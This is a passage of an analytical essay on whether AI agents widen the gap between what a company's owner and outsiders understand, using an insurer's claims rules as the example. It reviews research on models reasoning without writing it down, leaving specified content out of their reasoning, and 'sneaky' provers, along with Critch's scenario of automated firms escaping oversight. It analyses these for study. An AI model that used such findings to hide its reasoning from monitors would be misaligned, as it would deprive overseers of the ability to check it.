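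Fewer than one in fifty reasoning steps were consequential in the main test set, and AI judges were poor at finding them. The best judge without special training scored about a ninth of the highest score that measurement noise allowed. Training helped a lot where the model had got the answer wrong, but where it was right, the trained judges reached only 10–20% of the achievable score. When Du and colleagues asked a model for moral judgments and suggested an answer, it gave that answer 95% of the time, compared with 37% without the suggestion. With the suggestion, the share of responses with any consequential step fell from 58% to 15%, so in most cases the reasoning had little effect on the answer. These models were small and tested mostly on maths, and larger ones may differ.

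The evidence from larger models became less reassuring during 2026. In March, OpenAI reported that leading models were surprisingly bad at controlling the content of their reasoning when told to, and that this control declined quickly with more post-training, which follows a model's initial training on text. OpenAI considered the models' poor control good news for monitoring. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, had found that reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, can increase such control, as can training on text written by other models. This is hard to reconcile with the decline reported in March, and the effect may depend on the kind of training.

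Wang and colleagues also measured how well models reason without writing anything down. That ability improved with some changes in architecture and with lower perplexity (better text prediction). The pseudonymous writer draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*. This link is a problem because better text prediction is much of what makes a new model better. Wang and colleagues call both of their measures imperfect proxies, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

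AISI reached a similar conclusion in December from its pre-release tests of models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The earlier models that AISI tested could solve only problems that would take such a student at most about six minutes. Those figures come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over very long texts. AISI gave no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

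Insurance claims differ from maths problems, but valuing a claim for a sore neck probably takes less thought than a 40-minute competition problem. A model like Astra might therefore not need to write out its reasoning, and the insurer would have nothing to check the model's fluent explanation against.

Developers may be able to slow or reverse this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. The extra stage improved monitorability in all three models that the researchers had deliberately made less monitorable, and also in models they had not degraded. It would be good news if this works on the largest models, though it would add to the cost of training.

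The owner can also learn a lot without trusting the model's account of itself. The insurer can rerun a thousand old claims with the photographs removed. If the payments rise, the photographs were lowering them, whatever the agents wrote. This audit uses the same method as the hint experiment and works even on a model that doesn't write out its reasoning, but someone must first suspect that the photographs affect the payments.

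### Training a model to be checkable

Another approach is to have the model give an argument that somebody can check, without trying to learn how it reached its answer. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with grade-school maths problems. They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family only to get the right answer. It became accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unreadable. Contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, became slower and less accurate as training went on.

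The researchers then trained two models against each other. A small verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A much larger prover wrote the solutions and earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on the latest solutions from both roles. Over several rounds, the verifiers became harder to fool and the helpful solutions became clearer. The contractors also got better at judging the helpful solutions, which surprised the researchers because the checker in training had been a small model, not a person.

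The helpful prover ended up as easy to check as the original model and much more accurate, but it was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. This loss of accuracy in exchange for clarity is called a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the helpful prover's accuracy at roughly 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness.

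Kim and Lee's remedy is to have one model solve the problem and a separate translator rewrite the solution so that a weaker model can check it. In their experiment, the solver got 57.0% of test problems right and the translated solutions were right on 56.9%, while a prover trained with roughly the 2024 method got 22.3%. They concede that this prover may have done badly partly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

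The translator is "faithful" only in that it has to keep the solver's answer, not the reasoning that produced it. This hardly matters for a sum, because a valid proof is valid however anyone found it. It matters a great deal for an insurance claim, where the agents could produce a sound, checkable argument for paying $900 when the real reason was the photograph. Both experiments also relied on an answer key, which claims lack because nobody knows the correct payment for a sore neck.

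The 2024 experiment also suggests that legibility depends on the audience a model trains for. A verifier about a thousandth of the prover's size worked well. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to follow. When it was only a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and the provers were weak, though Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out poor settings as the cause. An insurer that wanted its agents' work to be checkable would most naturally choose a verifier that stands in for its own auditors, who know the policy wording and can open the file. The resulting explanation might be excellent for them and useless to a claimant, although the unexpected benefit to the contractors shows that training for one audience can help another.

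### How much does the owner have to understand?

The owner's insight can move further ahead of everyone else's without a full understanding of its AI, as long as the owner understands more than it did before and more than outsiders do. The director in the example probably understands more than before, but a company whose business has become far more complicated since AI took it over might not, even if its agents are honest. The evidence from 2026 also makes written reasoning look like a weaker safeguard than it did a year earlier.

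The claim that the insurer understands the system better than the claimant does is easier to defend, because nearly every limit on the insurer applies to the claimant as well. The agents' reasoning may be uninformative to both, but only the insurer can rerun a thousand claims without the photographs. The insurer would lose most of that advantage if it stopped examining the system. If it bought a sealed system from a vendor and only checked each quarter that costs had fallen, it would know the size of a payment but, like the claimant, not the reason for it.

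## Why does the owner's insight not reach outsiders?

The insurer's director can get an explanation of any claims rule by typing a question. Before a claimant can read the same explanation, someone at the company has to decide to release it, check the wording and accept the consequences. The agents' duty of confidentiality leaves that decision to the owner, so whether outsiders learn more when the owner does depends on whether the owner gains by telling them. AI affects that incentive far less than it affects how easily the owner can get an explanation.

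### Asking gets cheaper, telling hardly does

Suppose the insurer has 1,000 claims rules, including the force threshold. An explanation of a rule helps the company fix, drop or defend it. Suppose the value of an explanation ranges from $0 to $200, spread evenly across the rules. Before AI, an analyst took three hours at $60 an hour to explain a rule, so the company ordered explanations only for the 100 rules where they were worth more than $180. With AI agents, an explanation costs $2, mostly for the time someone spends reading it, so the company orders 990.

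Publishing an explanation earns the company $50 in goodwill and saved phone calls, but it costs $300 in lost advantage because rivals copy the rule and some drivers learn to get around it. The company must also pay for drafting, which for simplicity costs the same as the internal explanation.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of explaining one rule | $180 | $2 |
| Rules the company has explained to itself | 100 | 990 |
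| Company's total net gain from those explanations | $1,000 | about $98,000 |
| Company's loss from publishing one explanation | $430 | $252 |
| Explanations published | 0 | 0 |

Even free drafting would leave the company $250 worse off for each rule it published.

The table leaves out the benefit to outsiders because the insurer has no reason to count it. Suppose that being able to read a rule is worth $1,000 in total to claimants, doctors and regulators. Publishing it would then produce a net gain of about $750 after subtracting the insurer's loss. In theory, the claimants could pay the insurer $300 to publish the rule and still come out well ahead. But they are scattered, they don't know which rules exist, and they can't judge what a rule is worth to them until they have read it.

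The $300 also overstates the cost to society. If $200 of it is business that rivals win by copying the rule, they gain roughly what the insurer loses. Only the other $100 could be a loss to society as a whole, and part of that may go to people with real neck injuries. Smith draws a similar distinction in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford slides. A disclosure cost is pure waste from the firm's point of view, but disclosure may benefit others if the cost comes from competitors learning something useful. Secrecy also has some public value, because an insurer that expected rivals to copy every good rule would spend less on developing new ones, and some of those rules catch fraud that honest drivers pay for.

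The company publishes nothing in this example because every rule has the same $300 cost. Suppose instead that the lost advantage varies evenly across rules, from nothing to $600. Before AI, the company still publishes nothing, since drafting alone costs more than the $50 it would earn. With AI, it publishes every rule whose lost advantage is below $48, which covers about 80 rules. Outsiders are better off than before, although the company's lead over them has grown from 100 rules to more than 900. The 80 would be rules that the company has little reason to hide, such as how to photograph a bumper, and probably wouldn't include the force threshold.

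Drafting would also likely cost more than the assumed $2. If the agents tell the director something slightly wrong, the director may catch it with a follow-up question, but the same mistake on the company's website could turn up in a lawsuit. Lawyers would therefore want to read each page first. And if the agents adjust rules every week, a published explanation could be out of date within days.

### What a secret is worth

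In the United States, information can qualify as a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Publication permanently ends that protection, while waiting leaves the insurer free to publish later, so a director who is unsure how much disclosure would hurt the company has a reason to wait. Showing the rule to a regulator in confidence is usually less risky, so trade secrecy is a better argument against publishing the rule than against letting an examiner see it.

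The cost also depends on what a competitor could do with the information. If the insurer has signed an exclusive, cost-cutting deal with a chain of repair shops, rivals who hear about it can't copy it and may compete less hard, so the insurer is happy to announce it. But if the insurer has discovered that bumper photographs predict neck injuries, any rival with a photo app can use the same method. Smith explains that firms tend to disclose good news that discourages competitors and withhold good news that would help them. Claims rules that work well will often help competitors.

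AI may even make a secret more expensive to share. When the company's know-how was spread among forty adjusters, a rival that hired one of them got a partial and muddled version. The agents can put the threshold, the reasons for it and the savings on one clear page, which is as useful to a rival as it is to the director. *Voluntary Disclosure when Private Information and Proprietary Costs are Jointly Determined* (Verrecchia, Kim and Taylor, 2020) models a related possibility, in which a larger informational advantage for the manager brings a larger cost of disclosure. Earlier models treated the two as separate quantities. If clearer explanations raised the insurer's lost advantage from $300 to $400, the increase would cancel much of the saving on drafting, and publishing an explanation would leave the insurer $352 worse off.

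Companies already withhold information that everyone knows they have. Smith's slides collect several examples. Firms often black out parts of the contracts they must file with American securities regulators. Some withhold the results of individual divisions, although their internal accounts show them. On conference calls, managers sometimes refuse to answer questions that ask for sums of money, locations or times. In the underlying studies, the main explanation is commercial secrecy, though managers who withhold divisional results are also suspected of protecting themselves from their own shareholders.

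### If silence looked like bad news

So far, the benefit of publishing has been a fixed $50. Two papers give a reason to think the benefit would grow until almost every firm published. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, considered sellers who know more about their products than buyers do. If a seller can prove what it says, buyers have no reason to assume the best when it says nothing. Milgrom's buyers expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavorable.

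Imagine that every car insurer has a score from 0 to 100 for how fairly it pays claims for neck injuries, with insurers spread evenly across the range. Each can publish an audited score for free, and drivers will pay more for a fairer insurer. If nobody published, drivers would assume the average, 50, so every insurer above 50 would publish. The rest would then average 25, so those above 25 would publish too. The average of those left would drop to 12.5, then to about 6, and so on until only an insurer with a score of zero had nothing to gain from publishing.

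Economists call this process unravelling, and Smith proves that it can't stop halfway. Suppose drivers treat silent insurers as if they had some score P. Only insurers with scores of P or less would stay silent, so their average score would be below P. Drivers would be overrating them, and would eventually notice.

This is a serious objection to the idea that the owner's insight stays inside the company. If claims rules unravelled, the 990 explanations would become public soon after the company had them, and making explanations cheaper would leave outsiders better informed.

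A cost of disclosure halts the process, as Jovanovic showed in 1982 and Verrecchia in 1983. In Smith's version, an insurer with score *x* that publishes ends up with *x* minus the cost *c*. If it stays silent, it gets the average score of all the silent insurers. At the threshold *T*, where an insurer doesn't mind which it does, the two are equal:

*T* − *c* = the average of all scores below *T*

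With scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, the average score below *T* is *T*/2, so *T* is twice the cost of publishing. At a cost of 20, insurers scoring below 40 don't publish, and drivers treat each of them as a 20. An insurer with a score of 30 would be left with 10 if it published, compared with 20 if it didn't. At a cost of 50 or more, no insurer publishes.

Drivers in this model are right on average about the silent insurers, but they can't tell a 5 from a 35. How much AI helps them depends on what makes up the cost of 20. If it was all drafting and AI cuts it to 1, the threshold falls from 40 to 2 and nearly every insurer publishes. If 15 of it is lost advantage, the threshold can't fall below 30 however cheap drafting gets. The value of a secret may also fade with time, which Zhu, in *Verrecchia (1983)*, suggests as a reason some accounting news comes out late. The insurer might not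 mind disclosing its force threshold in five years, once every competitor has one.

Firms as a group gain nothing from publishing in this model. The silent insurers lose whatever the fair ones gain, so the average insurer is still treated as a 50, but 60% of insurers have each paid 20 to publish. Smith notes that a firm would prefer to commit in advance never to disclose. An industry could therefore resist a common scorecard even if most of its members would do well on it.

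Unravelling also needs an audience that notices when information is withheld. British comparison sites have asked for standardized claims data, which would be surprising if good insurers were already competing to prove their quality. Outsiders can see when a score from 0 to 100 is missing, but nothing shows them that a force threshold has gone unpublished.

The insurer could also publish a true but selective account, as the bank did with its rejected loan applicant, instead of staying silent or disclosing everything. Most readers would not be suspicious, as they might be if the insurer said nothing.

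### When outsiders can't tell what the owner knows

A company can also stay silent because it doesn't know the answer. Dye (1985) showed that this possibility is enough to stop unravelling even if disclosure costs nothing. Because uninformed managers can't prove that they have no information, managers with bad news can stay silent and pass for uninformed.

Smith's slides give the general solution, which takes a simple form for the insurers' scores. The silent group contains all the ignorant insurers, whose average score is 50, and the informed ones below the threshold *T*, whose average is *T*/2. An insurer exactly at the threshold must do equally well by publishing or hiding, so *T* equals the average of the whole silent group. That gives

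*T* = 100 × √*p* / (1 + √*p*)

If drivers think there is a 50% chance that an insurer doesn't know its own score, insurers that do know their scores stay silent when they score below about 41. The threshold falls to 24 at a 10% chance and to 9 at a 1% chance.

"We don't have that breakdown" has been a decent excuse in insurance, and it seems to have been true in the dispute over unpaid claims. The excuse gets much weaker once people know that an insurer has AI agents that could produce the breakdown quickly. If outsiders lower their estimate of the chance that an insurer lacks the information from 50% to 1%, the share of informed insurers that keep quiet falls from 41% to 9%. This is probably the best economic reason to expect AI to get more information to outsiders, and it doesn't require the owner to become more generous.

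The effect has limits. The threshold depends on the square root of *p*, so the chance of ignorance must be tiny before nearly everyone discloses what they know. Outsiders also need some idea of what the company's agents can do. And an owner can choose not to ask. A director who suspects that the force threshold hurts people with real injuries could avoid the question, and the logs would accurately show that the company did not know. *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (Ezell and Bucknall) includes influence over what research a company conducts among the ways that firms can obstruct scrutiny, and draws on the history of tobacco, drugs and chemicals. When asking costs $2, a sensible regulator would treat a company that never asked much like one that knew.

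Even when managers can't claim ignorance, disclosure still has a cost. An executive who refuses to give a figure on a conference call isn't pretending not to know it. Smith thinks Dye's model may suit a drug developer with a secure monopoly, where trial results arrive at unpredictable times and competitors can't do much with them. Where managers plainly have the information, he thinks disclosure costs more likely explain their silence. AI would make many companies fit this second case.

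### What happened when companies learned more about themselves

Companies improved their internal information long before language models existed. From the 1990s, many installed enterprise systems, software that keeps orders, stock, payroll and accounts in connected databases. Head office no longer had to combine spreadsheets from each subsidiary. Accounting researchers have studied what firms did with the better information, and not all of their results support the pessimistic view.

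Gallemore and Labro (2015), in *The Importance of the Internal Information Environment for Tax Avoidance*, found that companies with better internal information pay tax at lower rates, without adopting riskier tax strategies. Better information probably lowers their tax rates by improving coordination, since a multinational can shift profits to a low-tax country only if it knows where its profits arise and can document the prices its subsidiaries charge each other.

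In a 2013 draft, Gallemore and Labro used data on American companies from 1994 to 2010 and five measures of internal information: how soon after the year's end a firm announced its earnings, how accurate its own earnings forecasts were, whether its financial controls had serious weaknesses, how many analysts followed it, and how accurate those analysts were. On the four measures that vary by degree, the cash tax rate was 2.2 to 4.1 percentage points lower in the top fifth of firms than in the bottom fifth, and the average rate was 26%. For a company with $1 billion in pre-tax profit, that difference is $22 million to $41 million a year. Companies with a serious control weakness had a tax rate 5.1 points higher than those without one.

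These results show owners using better information for their own benefit, at some cost to public revenue. They don't show owners withholding information from outsiders, because the study measured tax payments, not disclosure. Several of the measures also rely on information that was already public. A company that understood itself perfectly but issued no forecasts would be missing from the forecast measure, which covered 8,963 company-years, compared with 32,591 for the speed of announcements. Firms that know a lot and disclose nothing matter most here, and they are the hardest to detect with this research.

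Evidence from public forecasts suggests that the owner's insight can reach outsiders. *The Effect of Enterprise Systems Implementation on the Firm Information Environment* (Dorantes, Li and colleagues, 2013) found that companies became more likely to issue earnings forecasts after they installed enterprise systems, and that the forecasts became more accurate. Managers can manipulate earnings to match their forecasts, but further tests suggested that the improvement came from better internal information. *Enterprise Risk Management and Management Earnings Forecasts* (Li, Stack and colleagues, 2025) reports the same two effects when firms start to manage all their risks together instead of department by department.

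*Risk-Based Forecasting and Planning and Management Earnings Forecasts* (Ittner and Michels, 2016) compares survey answers from 85 listed American firms about how they brought risk into their internal budgets and plans with the firms' public earnings forecasts. Firms with more sophisticated planning made smaller forecast errors, even after controls for how volatile each business was. Firms that worked out a range of outcomes and their probabilities also made smaller errors than firms that produced only one or a few figures. The link between planning and accuracy was weak for public forecasts of capital spending. The evidence is suggestive because the sample was small and the firms chose to answer the survey, although the researchers found no sign that self-selection explained the results.

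When enterprise systems made information easier to gather, companies told investors more about future earnings and also became better at reducing their tax. *Intended and Unintended Consequences of ERP System Implementation* (2023) reports that these systems are associated with more tax planning. It cites a PricewaterhouseCoopers estimate that tax departments spent over half their time gathering data and less than 30% analyzing it.

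*Does Tax Risk Attenuate the Positive Association between Internal and External Information Quality?* (Osswald, 2020) comes closest to a direct test. Osswald studied listed American companies from 1993 to 2012, assessing internal information by measures such as the speed of earnings announcements, and external information by analysts' errors, disagreement among analysts, and firm-specific movements in share price. On average, companies with better internal information also had better-informed investors. But the link disappeared in the fifth of companies with the riskiest tax positions, where a frank explanation to investors would also reach the tax authorities. It was also weaker among firms with doubtful tax benefits after a new accounting rule, FIN 48, raised the cost of claiming them.

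That is close to the cost model's prediction that better information reaches outsiders until disclosure gets expensive. The measures leave some room for doubt, because erratic tax payments may make a company harder to predict however much it discloses. Osswald's extra tests for business uncertainty and analysts' mistakes reduce this doubt but don't quite remove it.

The average result in these studies may not carry over from investors to insurance claimants, though an optimist could fairly say that it matters more than the exception. If AI does for claims rules what enterprise systems did for earnings forecasts, outsiders will learn more. But investors are unusual outsiders. A company needs their money, hundreds of professional analysts notice when it stops sharing information, and everyone finds out within a year whether a forecast was right. A forecast is also a single total, which gives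 competitors little to copy. A claimant with a sore neck has no comparable leverage over the insurer, and wants to know a rule rather than a total.

### When insight does get out

Owners do share what they know when withholding it would cost them money. Companies want good records partly to show the tax authorities. According to Chicago Booth Review's *How upgrading a company's internal reporting system can lead to lower effective tax rates* (2015), the Internal Revenue Service denied the American arm of the drugmaker Bayer more than $175 million in research tax credits for 1998 to 2004. Bayer insisted it was owed the credits, but expected to need several years to sort through the paperwork because its accounting system couldn't readily produce the evidence. AI agents might have done the job in days, and Bayer would gladly have given the results to the IRS, because the burden of proof lay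 with the company.

An insurer usually doesn't have to show that its threshold is sound, even though the claimant has to show that the neck injury is real. If an insurer had to justify any payment below the claimant's medical bills, it would have a reason to explain its decision in every such case, and AI would make those explanations cheap to produce.

Fear of being found out later can also prompt disclosure. Smith cites an estimate that models of voluntary disclosure can't explain how often managers publish bad news about earnings. In those models, managers care only about the current share price. Real managers may also want a reputation for candor, or worry that investors will sue them for withholding bad news. A similar worry could persuade the insurer to publish its error rate if it expected the figure to come out in court anyway. That worry would have much less effect if almost nobody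 contested small payments.

Somebody has to be able to check what the owner publishes, because a company that can make unverifiable claims about its fairness has no need to stay silent. Unravelling assumes that an auditor or the threat of a lawsuit keeps disclosures truthful. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that mandatory disclosure of AI systems similarly requires the agencies that receive the information to have the technical skill and staff to identify what is relevant and verify it.

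With AI, the insurer in the example loses $252 on each explanation it publishes, so it would publish if silence cost it more than that. A comparison site could make silence that costly by printing "won't say" beside the names of silent insurers, if enough drivers then switched insurers. A $3,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of enforcement would also be enough, since its expected cost is $300. Before AI, the cost of silence would have had to exceed $430 per rule, and the company would first have had to pay an analyst to find out what most of its rules did.

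## Can outsiders end up understanding less than before?

The insurer that would lose $252 on every explanation publishes none, just as it published none before it had AI agents. Outsiders may still end up understanding less than before, because they have also relied on memos, manuals and minutes of meetings, and on employees who talk to a reporter, testify in court or take a job elsewhere. When AI agents do the work, there may be fewer of these documents and employees, even if no one is trying to hide anything.

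### What forty adjusters left behind

Suppose the insurer had adopted its force threshold while it still employed forty human adjusters. A manager would have had to explain the rule in a memo so that all of them could apply it. A trainer would have gone over it in a meeting and added a page to the manual. Some adjusters would probably have complained by email that people can get hurt in slow crashes. Two years later, a claimant's lawyer could have obtained the memo, the manual and the emails through a court, and questioned an adjuster under oath.

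The AI agents adopted the threshold without a memo or a meeting, and the director found out by asking. The company doesn't need a manual either, because anyone with access to the agents can get a current explanation in a minute. However, a court generally can't order a company to hand over documents it never wrote.

A lawyer can still question the company itself. In American federal lawsuits, a company may have to name someone to answer for it, and must prepare that person properly. The insurer's representative could prepare by asking the agents, which might work better than interviewing forty adjusters, but the lawyer then depends heavily on how well one witness has prepared. In March 2026, in a copyright case that newspapers and authors had brought against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang found that OpenAI's witness was poorly prepared, and that the objections and the resulting answers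 had frustrated a fair examination of the company. The legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World quotes the finding in *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026).

Business partners also notice changes in what a company does. When an insurer's adjusters negotiated with repair shops over the phone, the shop owners learned what the insurer had stopped paying for and could tell their customers. If the insurer's agents settle estimates with the shops' agents, they can exchange thousands of messages overnight in codes and tables that suit software. Shop owners might then miss a change even if every message is stored.

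Rules that change quickly are also harder to study from outside. Suppose a lawyer sees 20 neck-injury claims a month and needs about 200 to work out a payment rule from the amounts paid. That takes ten months, which is soon enough to be useful if the rule lasts five years. If the agents change the rule every month, the 200 claims will have been paid under ten different rules, and the lawyer may not be able to work out any of them. A company with human adjusters had a reason to change its rules less often, because each change meant retraining people.

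These mechanisms are inferences from how offices work, and it is hard to say how large their effects would be. There is better evidence on how much outsiders learn from employees.

### How often do employees uncover fraud?

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read roughly 800 news articles per case to find out who had first brought the problem to light. This was not always the person the press called the whistleblower. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the insider the media had named.

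The companies' internal governance exposed about a third of the frauds. Of the remaining 152, employees exposed 17%, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5%. The media and industry regulators exposed 13% each, auditors about 10%, the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%, and private law firms 3%.

Dyck and colleagues attribute this pattern partly to the effort it takes to find evidence. Employees come across it in their normal work, while a securities regulator or a law firm has to look for it. At Northeast Utilities, for example, an employee came across apparent misconduct by management while trying to maintain safety standards. An AI agent doing that job might have noticed the same thing, but Anthropic and OpenAI currently tell their models not to report misconduct to outsiders on their own initiative.

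The 17% may understate employees' role, because they sometimes tip off journalists in secret. But inside information seems to matter less in the biggest scandals. When the researchers counted every case equally, access to inside information made a given kind of person 15 percentage points more likely to expose a fraud. When they weighted cases by fines and settlements, they could no longer distinguish the effect from zero, and the media's share rose to almost a quarter. So the largest scandals might still come out at companies with few employees. The study also covers only frauds that somebody caught, so it can't show how many stay hidden when nobody talks.

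A more recent survey found that employees played a larger role in exposing fraud. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, collected 2,402 cases that fraud examiners had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so they exposed roughly a quarter of all the cases. Vendors and customers supplied almost a third of the tips, and transactions between AI agents would cut these people out.

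However, the survey covers frauds against the employer, and outsiders rarely hear about those. Whistleblowers who didn't use a hotline most often told their direct supervisor. After the discovery, somebody alerted management in 64% of cases, the police in 27% and the media in 1%. Among organizations that didn't refer the matter to the police, 35% cited fear of bad publicity. An insurer, as the owner, wants to know if an adjuster is stealing from it. Claimants need to know if the adjuster is underpaying them on the insurer's behalf, and the survey has little data on such cases.

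Automation already helps owners catch people who steal from them. According to ACFE, frauds caught by automated monitoring had typically lasted seven months, compared with twelve for those uncovered through tips.

### Two hundred people who know, or ten

Suppose *n* employees know about a practice, and each has the same yearly chance *p* of telling outsiders. The chance that at least one of them does so within a year is

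1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 1%, a company with 200 informed employees has an 87% chance that someone speaks out. With 10 informed employees, the chance is just under 10%.

This calculation assumes that employees decide independently, which they don't, because they share an employer and often a boss. Suppose instead that half of all companies intimidate their staff so thoroughly that nobody ever talks, while each employee at the other half has a 2% chance of doing so. The average is still 1%, but the results change:

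| Employees who know | Chance someone speaks out, if they decide independently | The same chance, if half of companies silence everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 87% | 49% |
| 40 | 33% | 28% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% |
| 3 | 3% | 3% |

Assuming independence therefore exaggerates how much protection a large staff gives, but barely changes the figures for a small one. With or without that assumption, outsiders lose most of their chance of hearing from an insider when the informed group shrinks. At the insurer, that group could go from forty adjusters to perhaps the claims director, the finance chief and an engineer.

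If each of 200 employees has a 1% chance of speaking out in a given year, each of ten employees would need an 18% chance to make it as likely that at least one does. Rewards could make up part of the difference. American law gives people who expose fraud against the government 15–30% of the money the government recovers, and this applies to much of healthcare. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. But if a reward tripled each person's chance from 1% to 3%, the chance that at least one of ten employees would speak out in a given year would still be only 26%.

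The penalties for talking are also severe. In the same study, 82% of the employees who gave their names said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly altered. The few people left in charge of an automated department would probably be senior and well paid, with more to lose than a junior adjuster, so the 1% figure may be too high for them.

The number of people who know about the threshold doesn't have to fall, because an insurer could let every employee question its agents. A call-center worker might then understand the threshold better than most of the forty adjusters would have. But the company decides who may ask, and it can log every question. In 45% of the cases that employees exposed, the whistleblower stayed anonymous. Staying anonymous would be difficult if the company could see that only four people had ever asked about the threshold,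 one of them a week before the story appeared.

### An economy without a paper trail

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) describes a hypothetical economy that becomes harder to follow. Companies buy software that recommends management decisions, and soon let it run their staff. Companies that hold back are slower and lose business. Largely automated companies in construction, materials and utilities start trading with one another, and eventually form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it.

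Banks run by people are too slow for the web's deals, so its companies switch to digital currencies. Auditors then learn little because they have no transactions in ordinary money to follow. The companies' own boards can no longer tell whether the businesses serve people or merely appease them. Goods are plentiful and cheap, which makes it hard to prove harm in court. By the time people agree that the web's companies are working against their interests, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The web eventually uses up the land, water and oxygen that people need to live.

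Critch then varies the story. In one version, companies automate engineering before management. In another, banks automate quickly enough to keep up, and governments demand more frequent and detailed reports. But some countries attract the companies with looser rules and their economies boom, so stricter countries either relax their own rules or fall behind. Critch argues that competition to produce more can lead to the same outcome whoever takes each step, much as a group walking to a restaurant will get there whoever is in front. In the original story, the paper trail disappears because the banks are slow, not because anyone abolishes it to escape the auditors.

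The story assumes that automated companies can outcompete the rest by a wide margin, and that they end up with aims people can't read and wouldn't share. A company with faithful agents wouldn't end up with such aims, and its board could ask what the business was doing. Its auditors could still lose the paper trail, since faithful agents would have the same reason to abandon a slow payment system. But payments outside the banks can be traceable, and some digital currencies record every transaction on a public ledger. Competition between countries also matters less in a business like car insurance, where a company generally has to follow the rules of the place where its customers drive.

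Kulveit and colleagues similarly expect AI to do so much work, so quickly, that people may be unable to oversee it closely. They think companies that insist on strict human oversight will lose to those that don't. Both their argument and Critch's story are based on incentives rather than measurements.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such gradual scenarios leave out much of how societies respond to technology. Jedlička mainly criticizes the scenario by Kulveit and colleagues and a related one by Kasirzadeh. Both use feedback loops, but in Jedlička's reading every loop makes matters worse, and society slides toward catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička thinks people would notice, argue, organize and sometimes reverse the trend. Their response would depend on how they interpreted AI as well as on what it did.

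In Critch's story, regulators ask for reports and citizens call for a shutdown, but governments can't carry one out without a civil war. Jedlička's objection is still a good reason to doubt that this would happen everywhere. People don't need to understand a company to turn against it. The two senators who wrote to insurers about unpaid claims had no way to sort those claims by reason. Companies that nobody understands might well provoke laws that force them to keep better records.

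A backlash can also be misdirected. One of Jedlička's examples is a bank run, in which customers ruin a sound bank because they believe it is failing. Jedlička also presents the historical comparisons mainly as aids to thinking, so we can't use them to predict how soon a correction would come. If it came ten years after an insurer automated its claims, the old memos and the people who remembered them might be gone.

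### The case for better records

Losing the by-products of human work might not matter much if AI agents left better evidence. A human adjuster who values a sore neck at $900 may write two lines in the file and leave out the real reason. Three years later, he may have forgotten it or remember a more flattering one. Agents can store every photograph they used, the force they estimated, and the time and result of each step. With a saved copy of the model, a court's expert could also rerun the claim without the photographs to test whether they affected the valuation, which can't be done with a retired adjuster.

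People also tell AI systems things they might not put in a memo, which creates a new kind of by-product. A March 2026 Delaware court opinion, *Fortis Advisors v. Krafton*, shows how useful this can be. Krafton, a video-game company, had bought Unknown Worlds, the studio that makes *Subnautica*. It promised a further payment if sales were high enough and agreed to leave the studio's leaders in control unless it fired them for cause. In 2025 Krafton forecast a payment of $191.8 million.

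Krafton's chief executive, CH Kim, thought the contract was a bad deal. A colleague warned that firing the studio's leaders would probably not get Krafton out of paying, so Kim turned to ChatGPT, which replied that the payment would be difficult to cancel but later supplied a strategy for pressuring the studio. At its suggestion, Kim also set up a task force called "Project X". The judge quoted the chatbot's advice, found that Krafton had followed most of it over the next month, and ruled that Krafton had broken the contract. The remedy reinstated the studio's chief executive and extended the earning period by 258 days, according to *The CEO's Chatbot History At Trial* (Levine and Medina, 2026).

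The court got this evidence from Slack messages in which Kim had copied ChatGPT's advice to colleagues, as Levine and Medina explain. It didn't come from ChatGPT's logs, and Kim admitted at trial to having deleted relevant ones. The judge also drew on other messages between people at Krafton, including one in which an employee told a colleague that some people seemed to be looking for excuses not to pay. If Kim had instructed AI agents to carry out the plan without involving any colleagues, there might have been no Slack messages to find. So the case is good evidence that conversations with AI can reveal motives, but the court relied in large part on messages that people had sent each other.

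### What courts can obtain

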